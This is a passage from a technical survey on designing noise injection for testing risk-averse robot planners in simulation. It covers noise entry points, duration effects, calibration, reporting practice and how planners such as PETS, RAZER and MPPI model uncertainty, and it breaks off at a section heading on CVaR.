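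The zero-average zones make ContinuousLaserTag the clearest test of the four, but the comparison has weaknesses. It is unclear how much average return the cautious version of POMCPOW gives up, because the margin of error on the original's average is ±3.5, about as large as the difference between the two versions. With PFT-DPW, the cautious version had the better average, −6.3 against −13.3. Pariente and Indelman tuned the settings of all the planners to do well on a risk-averse score, which may have disadvantaged those that plan by averages. The tuned planners also searched to different depths, 11 steps for the original POMCPOW and 3 for the cautious version.

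Pariente and Indelman emphasise that the cautious POMCPOW reduced the risk-averse score by 97%, from 188.0 to 5.4. The cautious planner is designed to minimise this score, and they computed it from each planner's estimates of the state. The number of steps in the danger zones is better evidence.

### Lava and random steps

A task can also distinguish between some attitudes to risk but not others. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) used a small grid in which an agent must get past a pool of lava to reach a goal. The agent loses 0.035 points for each step, gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering the lava, and a run lasts at most 40 steps. With a fixed probability, the agent makes a random move instead of the one it chose, so the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the lava, is also the most dangerous.

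When 10% of moves were random, the best path for the average return ran closest to the lava, the path for CVaR over the worst 4% ran farther away, and the path for CVaR over the worst 1% ran farthest. When 5% were random, the two CVaR paths were identical, while the path for the average return still followed the edge. Halving the noise therefore made the two degrees of caution indistinguishable, but caution could still be told apart from risk neutrality.

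The two-route example has the same property. Planners that maximise CVaR over the worst 4% and the worst 1% switch routes at q = 0.8% and q = 0.2% respectively, so under noise that puts q at 5%, both choose the same route, while a risk-neutral planner chooses the other. An experimenter who wants to compare several degrees of risk aversion has to try several strengths of noise.

The paths on the grid may not be exactly optimal. Godbout and colleagues computed them with a 2015 method by Yinlam Chow and colleagues. Luo and colleagues report that later work found counterexamples to that method.

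The scoring also gave agents that had not learned to reach the goal a reason to jump into the lava, whatever their attitude to risk. An agent that waits for all 40 steps scores −1.4, while one that walks straight into the lava in two steps scores −1.07. Some of the agents that Godbout and colleagues trained learned to jump in, and others walked to a wall and stayed there. With one of the two training methods, agents stayed at a wall in 8 of 10 training runs for the worst-1% setting. Godbout and colleagues count these runs as failures of training, but the agents would look very cautious in a test that recorded only falls into the lava. A lava penalty of −2 would remove the incentive to jump in, but it would also give a risk-neutral agent more reason to keep away from the edge.

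## Injecting the noise: entry point, strength and duration

Once a task offers a safe way and a risky one, the experimenter has to decide where the noise enters the simulation, how strong it is and how long each disturbance lasts. A change in any of these can turn a hard test into an easy one. At each step, the simulator computes

x′ = f(x, u, F, θ)

where x is the current state, x′ the next state, u the command, F any outside force and θ the physical properties of the robot and its surroundings, such as mass and friction. Noise can enter through any of these, through what the controller observes, or through the score. In the table, w is a random disturbance, usually with a mean of zero.

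| Entry point | Formula | Place in the step | Real cause it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | x′ = f(x, u, F, θ) + w | After the simulator has computed the new state | A sudden slip or jolt |
| Action, additive | u + w replaces u | Between the controller and the simulator | Play in the joints, errors in the motor electronics |
| Action, proportional | u × (1 + w) replaces u | Between the controller and the simulator | Motors whose errors grow with effort |
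| External force | F + w replaces F | Alongside the command | Wind, a bump from a person |
| Observation | The controller sees x + w | Before the controller chooses | Sensor error |
| Physical parameters | θ + w replaces θ | Usually once, before the run | A heavier load, a slippery floor, wear |
| Reward | r + w replaces r | After the step, in the score | The cost of damage or a fine |

### State noise

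State noise moves the robot or changes its speed without a physical cause. It is easy to program, but it can create situations that no real robot could get into. A random change in position may put a foot inside the floor or a finger inside a box. The simulator's contact forces then push the two bodies apart, sometimes hard enough to knock the robot over. A test would count this as a fall, although no planner could have prevented it. This problem is most likely with large noise, as in the version of Noisy-HalfCheetah where a leg can jump 26 degrees in one step.

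State noise also adds energy. If a body of mass m moves at speed v and the noise changes its velocity by w, with variance σ², its average kinetic energy becomes

E[½m(v + w)²] = ½mv² + ½mσ²

Velocity noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s adds 0.02 joules per step, on average, to a 4 kg torso. At 500 steps per second this comes to 10 watts, which the robot's joints and motors have to absorb.

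Adding noise only to the velocities avoids the sudden overlaps. An experimenter who needs noise in the positions can redraw any sample that causes an overlap, but this weakens the noise near walls and objects, where it matters most.

### Action noise

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu et al., 2025) tested the robustness of trained policies on eight simulated tasks by adding normally distributed noise of several strengths to the commands. The simulator accepts only commands between −1 and 1, so the researchers had to clip any noisy command outside that range.

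Clipping makes the noise weaker and biased near the limits. Suppose that a controller runs a motor at full power, u = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. Clipping removes all the positive errors, so the average command becomes

1 − σ/√(2π) ≈ 1 − 0.40σ

and the standard deviation falls to about 0.58σ. With σ = 0.1, the motor runs at 96% of full power on average, with a spread of 0.058 instead of 0.1. A planner that often uses full power therefore gets less noise than one that uses half power, and may look more robust than it is. If the experimenter limits the planners' own commands to between −0.7 and 0.7, noise with σ = 0.1 reaches the simulator's nearer limit in at most one command in 740, but the robot also has less power to recover.

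Lee and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every action, in both training and evaluation, and described this as 5% of the action range. If commands run from −1 to 1, however, 0.05 is 5% of the largest command but only 2.5% of the full range. A percentage reported without the command limits can therefore be off by a factor of two.

The effect also depends on what the command controls. An error in a motor's torque acts on the joint directly. If the command is a target angle, a lower-level controller moves the joint towards it and smooths out rapid errors. Whether each joint gets its own random number matters too. The *Action Disruptor* in Robust Gymnasium, a suite of disturbed benchmarks, adds the same number to every joint's command, which pushes all the joints in the same direction.

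Proportional noise has a standard deviation of s × |u|, where s is the relative error, so a robot that moves gently gets less noise. A planner may slow down for this reason, and an experimenter can easily mistake that for a general preference for slow movement. With additive noise of a similar size, the same planner might have no reason to slow down.

### External forces

A random force is usually the most realistic way to disturb the robot's body, because the simulator computes its effects. The floor can resist the push, and the robot's weight limits how far it moves.

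The description of an injected force has to include the body it acts on, the point of contact and the direction. A push at the centre of mass moves the robot sideways, while the same push at the shoulder also tips it over. The robot can turn to face a force that always points north, but not one that always points to the robot's left.

In MuJoCo, an applied force stays in effect until the program changes it. If an experimenter means to shove the robot briefly but forgets to reset the force, it will keep pushing the robot at constant strength.

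### Observation noise

You et al. also added normally distributed noise to the controller's observations, using five different standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.1. This noise doesn't change the robot's true position, but the robot may still fall because the controller responds to the wrong position. When all observations get the same strength of noise, its physical size depends on their units, so a standard deviation of 0.1 is 10 centimetres for a height in metres and about 6 degrees for an angle in radians.

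Observation noise mainly tests how well a controller estimates the robot's state. If a robot stands still and its position readings have independent errors of 2 centimetres, averaging 16 of them reduces the error to half a centimetre. A robot with a good estimator can walk safely along a path where one with a poor estimator would fall, even if their planners have the same attitude to risk. An experimenter comparing route choices should give all the planners the same estimator, or the true state.

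Real sensors also make errors that averaging cannot remove. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), Ongan, Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to swing along monkey bars, which it finds with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. During training, the researchers gave each measured distance a random error with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, dropped or corrupted 1% of the readings, and froze whole frames with a probability of 0.1. They also varied the sensor's mounting angle by up to 5 degrees and its position by up to 2 centimetres. Taking more readings won't reduce the mounting error if it stays the same throughout a run.

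A setting's name can be misleading. The "state" noise in Robust Gymnasium, for example, is observation noise, because it changes only the input the controller receives.

### Physical parameters

Experimenters often vary the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. You et al. multiplied the mass of every body by factors from 0.25 to 1.75 to test policies on robots they had not trained on. Ongan et al. varied friction from 0.3 to 2.0, the mass of each link by up to 20%, and the torso's mass from 2 kg below its normal value to 5 kg above.

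These values usually stay fixed during a run, so a controller that adapts can learn from the first few steps that the floor is slippery. This makes them closer to epistemic uncertainty than to a gust of wind. They also make failure rates harder to interpret. A 10% rate may mean that every robot falls occasionally, or that the robots on the slipperiest tenth of floors always fall and the others never do. Repeating each set of values several times with different action or force noise would distinguish the two.

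An experimenter should also check that the change has taken effect. In Robust Gymnasium's *Environment Disruptor*, the "robust_force" setting draws new values for the joints' damping and friction rather than pushing the robot. The published step function writes these values to the model file but does not reload it.

### Random penalties in the score

The last entry point, the reward, leaves the robot's motion undisturbed. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause used it in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where they trained policies entirely from recorded data. Their reward for HalfCheetah at each step is

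original reward − 70 × I × B

where I is 1 if the runner exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 with a probability of 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The speed limit is 4 for policies trained on recordings of a mediocre runner and 10 for those trained on recordings of an expert. For Walker2D and Hopper, the random penalty applies when the torso leans too far, and the run ends if the lean reaches twice that limit.

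Armengol Urpí and colleagues intend the HalfCheetah penalty to represent a rare but catastrophic event, the robot breaking. But in a 200-step test, a runner that stays above the limit is penalized about 20 times and carries on at the same speed. Its chance of finishing without a penalty is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. For breakage to occur in only 10% of such runs, its probability would have to be about 0.05% per step.

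The penalty is also so large that it does not clearly separate risk-averse policies from risk-neutral ones. It averages 7 points for each step above the limit, while the original task gives about one point per step for each metre per second of speed. Breaking the 4 m/s limit therefore raises the average return only if the runner goes faster than 11 m/s, and breaking the 10 m/s limit only if it goes faster than 17 m/s. With good enough data, a risk-neutral policy should slow down too, as the one in the study did on the expert data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues explain that most of those recordings were above the limit and had a low average score under the new rewards.

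Their simpler example, a car on a straight road, is a better test. The car loses 10 points per step and gains 370 at the goal, and each step above the speed limit has a 0.2 probability of losing it another 25. The risk-neutral policy reached the goal in 24 steps, 13 of them above the limit, and its return averaged 79.8 over all runs and 15.6 over the worst tenth. The risk-averse policy never broke the limit and took 33 steps, and its return averaged 48.0 on both measures. Speeding saved nine steps, worth 90 points, but added about 65 points in penalties on average, so a policy that slowed down gave up average return to avoid bad runs.

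Later studies have reused or changed the HalfCheetah scheme. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, keep the penalty of 70 but halve its probability, and use speed limits of 10 and 5. They find that one of their policies in some cases breaks the limit slightly more often to get a higher return, because the penalty is light and doesn't end the run. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* replace the penalty with zero-mean noise in one part of the track.

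| HalfCheetah version | Random term in the score | Where it applies | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armengol Urpí and colleagues | −70 with probability 0.1 | Speed above 4 or 10 | −7 |
| Fukazawa and colleagues | −70 with probability 0.05 | Speed above 10 or 5 | −3.5 |
| *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* | Normal, standard deviation 50 | Position below −0.5 | 0 |
| *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* | Normal, standard deviation 10 | Position below −3 | 0 |

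Like the danger zones in ContinuousLaserTag, the two versions that average zero are better tests of risk aversion, but the first has stronger noise. Over 100 steps in the noisy part, its random terms have a standard deviation of 500 points, compared with 100 in the second.

A policy can also avoid the penalties by failing to learn the task. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that one method looked safest on Walker2D because it had not learned to walk properly. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, which keeps the 2021 probability and lean limits, attributes part of its advantage over older risk-averse methods to a better underlying learning algorithm. To isolate the effect of risk aversion, a study needs to compare the same algorithm with and without it. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses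 the scheme to infer rewards from ten demonstrations by a risk-averse expert.

*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) applies random penalties to a planner that uses a diffusion model, which gradually refines random numbers into a plan of future motions. The user can change how strongly the planner avoids risk without retraining it. With recordings of a mediocre HalfCheetah runner, when the planner focused on the worst 20% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, the mean return rose from 408 to 452, but the average over the worst tenth of runs fell from 305 to 271. The same pattern appeared with all three sets of recordings.

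Gong's comparisons with other methods are harder to trust. Gong gives a maximum run length of 500 steps, but the HalfCheetah scores for two older methods on the mediocre and expert recordings are identical to those that Armengol Urpí and colleagues measured over 200 steps. If the new planner ran for longer, it had more time to collect reward. With one set of Walker2D recordings, every method averages higher over its worst tenth of runs than over all its runs, which is impossible, so the two columns may have been swapped.

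### Why strength means little without duration

For noise that does disturb the motion, the standard deviation alone does not determine how hard the test is. Suppose that random sideways forces act on a free body of mass m. The program draws a new force every dt seconds, independently of the others, from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Each force changes the velocity by F × dt / m, so it adds s² × dt² / m² to the variance of the velocity. In T seconds there are T / dt draws, and the total variance is

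(T / dt) × s² × dt² / m² = s² × T × dt / m²

The variance is proportional to how long each force lasts, because short forces largely cancel out while a longer one keeps pushing in the same direction. The next table gives the result after one second for s = 5 N and m = 4 kg. It also gives the spread in position, which is approximately the spread in velocity multiplied by T/√3 when there are many draws.

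| Each force lasts | Draws in one second | Spread in velocity | Spread in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 s | 500 | 0.056 m/s | 3 cm |
| 0.01 s | 100 | 0.125 m/s | 7 cm |
| 0.1 s | 10 | 0.395 m/s | 23 cm |
| 1 s | 1 | 1.25 m/s | 63 cm |

A robot that walks 10 centimetres from an edge would be fairly safe in the first case and in serious danger in the third, even though "force noise with a standard deviation of 5 N" would be an accurate description in both papers. The calculation ignores friction and the robot's own corrections, so the spread for a walking robot would usually be smaller. In BridgeMaze, each gust lasts five simulation steps, so the wind changes the cube's velocity about 2.2 times (√5) as much as it would if it were redrawn at every step.

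Changing the simulator's time step can therefore change the test by accident. If the program draws a new force at every step, shortening the step from 0.01 to 0.002 seconds reduces the spread in velocity by a factor of 2.2. If the program uses state noise, adding a random amount with variance σ² to the velocity at every step, the total variance is σ² × T / dt, so the same change makes the spread 2.2 times larger. To keep the effect constant, the experimenter has to hold s² × dt fixed for independent forces and σ² / dt fixed for state noise. A simpler solution for forces is to set the holding time in seconds and keep it the same when the time step changes.

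Real gusts do not switch on and off at regular intervals. An experimenter can make the force change gradually instead:

next force = ρ × current force + √(1 − ρ²) × new draw

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and the force's standard deviation stays at s if the new draws also have standard deviation s. With ρ = exp(−dt/τ), the force's correlation with its earlier values fades over about τ seconds. Over a period much longer than τ, the force produces as much spread in velocity as independent forces that each last 2τ. The wind in *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) also changes gradually, as a random walk.

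A longer gust is stronger but also easier to counter. A planner that replans every 30 milliseconds can respond about three times during a 0.1-second gust, but a 2-millisecond gust is over before it can respond. Changing the duration therefore changes both how much force the robot has to deal with and how much the test depends on recovery.

### Noise everywhere or only in some places

When noise acts everywhere, a robot can show caution only in how it moves, as Solo8 did by keeping farther from the fragile object. When noise is confined to a region or a range of speeds, the planner has a clearer choice, which the experimenter can measure as the share of time the robot spends in the noise.

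The policy needs observations that let it locate the noise. The usual observations for HalfCheetah leave out how far the robot has travelled, so a policy could not identify a noisy stretch of track. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* and *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* both add the robot's position to the observations.

A planner that runs across a windy bridge may be managing its risk well, even though it looks reckless. The longer the robot stays in the wind, the farther the wind can push it. With independent forces, the spread in position grows with the time spent in the wind to the power of 1.5. A robot that crosses at twice the speed therefore drifts about a third as far, provided it is no less stable at that speed.

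Noise that starts only above a speed limit removes this advantage, but if the noise changes the robot's velocity, one disturbance can push the robot over the limit and expose it to more. A planner that aims for a speed just below the limit will then spend some time in the noise unintentionally. The experimenter can measure how often this happens by recording both the planned and actual speeds.

### Calibrating the strength

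An experimenter who chooses the noise level after comparing the planners may favour one of them without meaning to. It is better to set the level beforehand with a reference controller, such as an ordinary risk-neutral planner that is not part of the comparison:

1. Choose the entry point, time step and duration, and keep them fixed.
2. Close the safe route and run the reference controller without noise. It should succeed every time.
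3. Add noise too weak to have any effect, then double its strength repeatedly until the controller fails in most runs. Use a few hundred runs at each level.
4. Open only the safe route and repeat the sweep. Failures should remain rare at the levels that cause trouble on the risky route.
5. Choose several levels, including zero, and record them before testing the planners with new random seeds.

The noise strength has to be increased in small steps because the failure rate rises steeply with it. Suppose a 4 kg robot takes one second to pass 3 centimetres from a ledge, while a new random force acts on it every 2 milliseconds. If the robot makes no corrections, a standard deviation of 2.8 N in the force spreads its final position by about 1.8 centimetres, and it ends up over the edge in 5% of runs. Halving the strength reduces the rate to 0.05%, and doubling it raises the rate to 21%.

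In the earlier two-route example, a risk-neutral planner and one that maximises CVaR over the worst 10% behaved differently only when the risky route failed in 2% to 20% of runs. On this ledge, the noise that causes 20% of runs to fail is only 2.4 times as strong as the noise that causes 2% to fail. A sweep that increases the strength tenfold at each step could easily miss this range, but one that doubles it will always test at least one strength within it. A real controller corrects some of the drift, so the experimenter will probably need stronger noise than the calculation suggests.

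You et al. used the same five strengths of observation noise for all eight of their tasks. This prevented them from choosing a favourable level for each task, but a level that hardly affects one robot may make another fall immediately. A calibrated test would set each task's levels according to the reference controller's failure rate on that task.

### How large the pushes are in humanoid training

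Published training settings can help an experimenter decide where to start. Ongan and colleagues disturbed their humanoid in simulation as follows:

| Disturbance | Range | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the torso | ±25 N | At the start of a run and every 0–20 s |
| Torque on the torso | ±10 N m | At the start of a run and every 0–20 s |
| Sudden change in horizontal velocity | ±0.5 m/s | Every 0–5 s |
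| Sudden change in vertical velocity | ±0.25 m/s | Every 0–5 s |
| Sudden change in rotation speed | ±0.5 rad/s | Every 0–5 s |

Sudden changes in velocity are a form of state noise, although engineers commonly call them pushes. A force of 25 N is about 6% of the weight of a 40 kg robot. It would have to act for 0.8 seconds to change the velocity of a free body of that mass by 0.5 m/s, so the largest velocity change is a much stronger disturbance than a brief push of 25 N.

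Ongan and colleagues do not specify how long each force lasts. If it lasts for one 5-millisecond simulation step, it changes the velocity of a 40 kg robot by 0.003 m/s, which would hardly affect its motion. If it continues until the next draw, it may last many seconds, and the robot has to lean against it.

The real robot completed the whole monkey-bar sequence in 14 of 15 trials, so training with these disturbances is compatible with good performance on hardware. This result doesn't show that the ranges match real pushes, and Ongan and colleagues don't base them on hardware data as they do their battery and lidar models. They also chose the ranges to train a robust policy, whereas a test of risk avoidance needs noise that makes one route clearly more dangerous than another. Such a test therefore still needs a sweep of noise settings, for which these ranges are a reasonable starting point.

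### What to report

To let other researchers reproduce the noise, a paper should state:

- the quantity that the noise changes and the exact point in the simulation step, preferably with the code
- the shape and mean of the distribution, and its standard deviation or variance, with units for each component
- whether each joint or body gets its own random draw or they share one
- the simulator's time step, the interval between control decisions, and how long each disturbance lasts or how gradually it changes
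- the region, speeds or times in which the noise acts, with the axes and the boundaries
- for commands, the limits, any clipping, and whether the penalty for effort uses the command before or after the noise
- for forces, the body, the point of contact and the direction, and whether the direction turns with the robot
- for physical parameters, how often the program draws new values
- whether the noise was present in training, in evaluation or in both
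- the simulator version and the random seeds, with a separate random number generator for the noise, so that a planner's own random search does not change the disturbances
- how the experimenter chose the noise levels, and how often the reference controller failed on each route at each level

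## What the planner knows about the noise and how it uses it

The same injected noise can test different abilities, depending on what the planner's model contains. An experimenter can build the true noise into the model, let the planner learn it from data, or leave it out.

### The true noise, a learned model or no warning

A planner with the true noise model, as in the tests with the slipping box and the leaning robot, has the correct probability of every disturbance. If it still chooses the dangerous option, the cause must be its search, the number of outcomes it predicts, or how it weighs risk.

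A planner with a learned model also needs data from the dangerous places, and its estimate of the noise can be too low or too high. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) describes the effects of both errors on a planner with a limit on the probability of collision. A planner that underestimates the uncertainty respects the limit in its predictions but collides more often in practice, while one that overestimates it may find no acceptable path and stop.

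An extreme overestimate of the noise can make the planner take risks again. Suppose a planner rejects any path with more than a 5% chance of hitting a person, and one path crosses a 1-metre stretch centred on the person's predicted position. If the planner assumes the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, it calculates a 68% chance that the person is in that stretch and rejects the path. If it assumes a standard deviation of 12 metres, it calculates a chance of only 3.3% and accepts the path.

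Serfling and colleagues recommend comparing predicted risks with outcomes. One measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of a collision and y is 1 if a collision happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a planner predicts a 2% risk in each of 100 runs and collides in 20, its score is 0.19. Predicting 20% would have scored 0.16. In a noise test, this comparison can distinguish a planner that accepted a known risk from one that underestimated it.

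A planner with no noise in its model can still keep its distance from obstacles if it has a safety margin. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) bases this margin on the model's recent prediction errors. After each step, the planner compares the measured state with the predicted one and smooths the error over recent steps. When the smoothed error is large, the planner treats obstacles as larger and commits less strongly to the action sequence that looks best.

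In one of their simulations, a point mass had to get around a circular obstacle to a goal behind it. The planner's model assumed that the motors responded at once, but they lagged with a time constant of 0.9 seconds. An ordinary planner with this wrong model succeeded in 64% of 50 trials, and the adaptive one in 94%. The adaptive planner took slightly longer to reach the goal, 249 steps instead of 233. With a two-jointed arm, success rose from 56% to 96%, and the time to the goal fell from 101 steps to 26. Giving up performance for safety should not make a planner four times faster, so the ordinary planner must have been handling the arm badly.

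These results may not carry over to injected noise, because most of the model's errors were systematic. A lagging motor causes a similar error each time, while random pushes with a mean of zero do not. A margin that grows with past errors also comes too late for some tests. On the three bridges, such a planner would have no sign of the wind until the cube was already in it. If the planner has no noise model, a test mainly measures recovery and the size of the safety margin, and can't show whether the planner would avoid a risk it could foresee.

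### Random candidates are not disturbances

Many planners use random numbers to search for a good plan. In model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, the planner adds random changes to its current action sequence many times over and predicts the cost J of each result. It then takes a weighted average of the sequences, with weights proportional to

exp(−J / λ)

so that cheap sequences count for more. The setting λ, called the temperature, controls how much more. Srirangam, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SCRAMPPI*, point out that these random changes explore candidate controls and are not the external disturbance. Their model has a separate term for the disturbance.

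Even so, the search can make a planner look cautious. Suppose an MPPI planner with a deterministic model samples candidate paths that are normally distributed around the edge of a ledge, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. Candidates that fall have a high cost and get almost no weight. The rest lie 1.6 centimetres from the edge on average, so the planner moves its path away from the edge although its model contains no disturbance.

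The experimenter can test for this by changing the noise in the planner's model while keeping the search settings fixed. If the distance from the edge stays the same, the planner is not responding to the predicted disturbance.

### The cross-entropy method

The planners in the four early tests search with the cross-entropy method. *Sample-efficient Real-time Planning with Curiosity Cross-Entropy Method and Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes the basic procedure, which works as follows when the planner predicts several rollouts for each candidate:

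1. Draw N action sequences, each H steps long, from a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation at each step.
2. For each sequence, predict B rollouts from the robot's current state, with different random disturbances in each.
3. Add up the cost of each rollout and average the B totals.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest averages.
5. Set the mean and standard deviation of the distribution to those of the K sequences. Return to step 1 and repeat for a few rounds.
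6. Carry out the first action, measure the new state and start again.

The basic version discards its distribution after each action and starts again from a mean of zero. Vlastelica and colleagues used an improved version from *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020). It shifts the old plan forward by one step and makes consecutive random actions similar to each other, so that the robot moves instead of trembling. In that paper's experiments, the improved method needed 2.7 to 21.9 times fewer samples to reach 90% of the best older method's performance.

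Predicting several rollouts for each candidate sequence takes a lot of computation. The settings for the bridges call for three rounds of 128 sequences of 30 steps, so a planner that predicted 20 rollouts per sequence would have to compute 230,400 steps before every move. Planners therefore often use only a few rollouts per sequence, which makes rare failures hard to detect.

### Rare failures and lucky candidates

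If a sequence fails with a probability of 2%, the chance that 20 predicted rollouts contain no failure is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The planner has no evidence of the danger in two out of three cases. It would need 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

Averaging a few rollouts gives the correct value in the long run, but any one average is usually too optimistic and occasionally far too pessimistic. In the earlier two-route example, suppose that the short route returns 10 if the robot gets through and −190 if it falls, and that it falls in 3% of runs. The true average is 4, so a risk-neutral planner should take the safe route, which returns 6. But with 20 rollouts, there is a 54% chance that none contains a fall, in which case the short route appears to return 10 and the planner takes it.

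An observer could easily mistake this for risk-seeking. The experimenter can check by increasing only the number of rollouts. If the planner then takes the safe route, it was already set up to avoid the loss, but the smaller set of rollouts had missed it.

Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose the planner tries 128 candidates, each of which fails half the time, and predicts five rollouts for each. Each candidate has a 1/32 chance of succeeding in all five, so about four of the 128 will do so, and about 20 will fail only once. If the planner keeps the best ten, it will typically keep the four with no failures and six that failed once. Together, these ten appear to fail 12% of the time instead of 50%. The planner then centres its next round on them, although they are no better than the rest.

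More rollouts reduce this bias, but slowly. With 50 rollouts per candidate, the luckiest of the 128 would still appear to fail only about a third of the time. The planner can reduce the bias with less computation by predicting fresh rollouts for only the ten best candidates. At 100 rollouts each, that takes 1,000, compared with 12,800 for all 128. The planner can also use the same set of random disturbances for every candidate, so that none does well just because it got gentler gusts.

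### How an ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty

A planner that learns its model needs to distinguish whether its predictions vary because the world is random or because it has too little data. PETS, the planner that averages cost in the early tests, has a model that can do this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes the model, which is built from five neural networks, each predicting a normal distribution for the next state instead of a single value.

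For one component of the state, training minimises

error² / σ² + log σ²

averaged over the data, where the error is the difference between the observed value and the predicted mean, and σ is the predicted standard deviation. A large σ makes errors cheaper but increases the second term. The average is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error, so the network learns how noisy each situation is. This is its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

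Each network trains on its own random resample of the data. The networks' predictions differ more where data is scarce, and Chua and colleagues use this difference as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose all five networks have learned from many crossings of a windy bridge. They might each predict an average sideways drift of about zero with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so the aleatoric uncertainty is large and the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. On a bridge the robot has never visited, the networks might each predict a standard deviation of 1 centimetre but give average drifts of −8, −3, 0, 4 and 7 centimetres. The aleatoric estimate is then small, but the epistemic uncertainty is large because the predicted averages have a standard deviation of 5.3 centimetres.

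To evaluate an action sequence, PETS starts several rollouts from the current state. At each step it picks a network for each rollout, draws a next state from that network's prediction and continues from there. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains that each rollout gets its own predicted reward for the whole path. The planner therefore has information about both kinds of uncertainty, but it uses only the average of these rewards.

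The spread of the rollouts combines both kinds of uncertainty. Chua and colleagues note that if each rollout keeps the same network throughout, the planner can separate the two afterwards by comparing the spread within each network's rollouts with the differences between networks. Vlastelica and colleagues let the rollouts switch networks at random, so their planner, RAZER, also has each network predict a path without random draws and measures how much the networks disagree along these paths.

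The separation is imperfect. A network that has learned the physics badly makes large errors, and its variance estimate includes them as noise. Chua and colleagues also warn that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values far from the training data. An unfamiliar place may therefore look noisy or free of noise.

Vlastelica and colleagues keep the variance within fixed limits, which in BridgeMaze allow standard deviations from about 0.007 to 7.4. The windy area is only 7.2 units wide, so these limits do little to make the estimate accurate, though they do prevent numerical breakdown. The model still needs data from the bridge.

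### Penalising variance and seeking unfamiliar places

RAZER adds this penalty to the average cost of an action sequence:

w_A × Σ √(average predicted variance at step t)

The sum is over the steps of the plan, and the average is over the rollouts. When the weight w_A is 0, aleatoric uncertainty affects the ranking only through the average cost.

This penalty applies even if no rollout includes a rare failure, because strong wind is much easier to detect than the one gust in fifty that causes a fall. A learned network outputs its variance directly, so even one rollout gives some indication that a bridge is windy. Copies of the simulator don't output a variance, but the spread of 20 rollouts is enough to estimate a normal distribution's standard deviation to within about 16%.

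The size of the penalty depends on the units of the state. BridgeMaze's state includes positions, rotations and velocities, and measuring the positions in centimetres instead of metres would multiply their standard deviations by 100. Vlastelica and colleagues also tried entropy, which grows with the logarithm of the variance. With entropy, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 centimetres adds as much to the penalty as raising it from 1 to 2 metres. They found that using the variance directly made RAZER much more risk-averse and was easier to tune.

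For exploration, RAZER can also subtract a bonus from the cost:

w_E × Σ √(variance of the networks' predicted means + variance of their predicted variances)

In BridgeMaze, Vlastelica and colleagues collected the training data with w_E = 0.05. An experimenter testing risk avoidance should normally set w_E to zero after training, or the robot may enter a dangerous area because the area is unfamiliar.

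### Chance constraints and the fitted Gaussian

A variance penalty discourages unpredictability wherever it occurs, while a chance constraint concerns a particular forbidden zone. RAZER computes the probability of entering the zone in four steps:

1. Predict several rollouts of the action sequence.
2. At each future step, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every coordinate across the rollouts.
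3. Fit a normal distribution with these values, treating the coordinates as independent.
4. Calculate how much of the distribution lies inside the zone.

If the zone runs from a to b in one coordinate, the probability for that coordinate is

Φ((b − μ) / σ) − Φ((a − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a box-shaped zone, RAZER multiplies the probabilities for all the coordinates. It then adds a fixed penalty for each step at which the result is above the limit δ.

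The fitted distribution lets the planner estimate a small risk even if none of its rollouts enters the zone. This works well if the true distribution is also roughly bell-shaped. Chua and colleagues consider a Gaussian reasonable when the randomness has a single peak. The position of a box that may slip has two peaks, because the box ends up either in the gripper or on the table.

Suppose a box normally stays within about a centimetre of its planned position, but in 2% of runs it slips and lands around 30 centimetres away, inside a forbidden zone that runs from 25 to 35 centimetres. Its displacement then has a mean of 0.6 centimetres and a standard deviation of 4.3. A Gaussian with these values puts the probability of entering the zone at about one in 100 million, so the plan would pass a 1% limit even though the true probability is 2%. Counting the rollouts that enter the zone would avoid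 this error, but estimating a 2% risk well would take hundreds of rollouts.

The fit can also exaggerate the danger. If half the rollouts pass an object on the left and half on the right, the Gaussian peaks in the middle, where the object is. A planner could then reject a plan even though none of its rollouts touch anything.

The limit also applies to each step separately. If a robot had an independent 1% chance of entering the zone at each of 30 steps, it would enter at least once in 26% of runs. The risks at neighbouring steps are usually closely related, so the real share of runs should be lower, but it can still be well above 1%. The experimenter should therefore compare the failure rate of whole runs with a prediction for whole runs.

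Serfling and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a higher σ, which is a setting and not a standard deviation, makes the limit on collision probability stricter or looser. They write the constraint as a probability of at most 1 − σ, but they also describe σ itself as the maximum, and their planner rejects candidates with a probability above σ.

### CVaR over predicted rollouts

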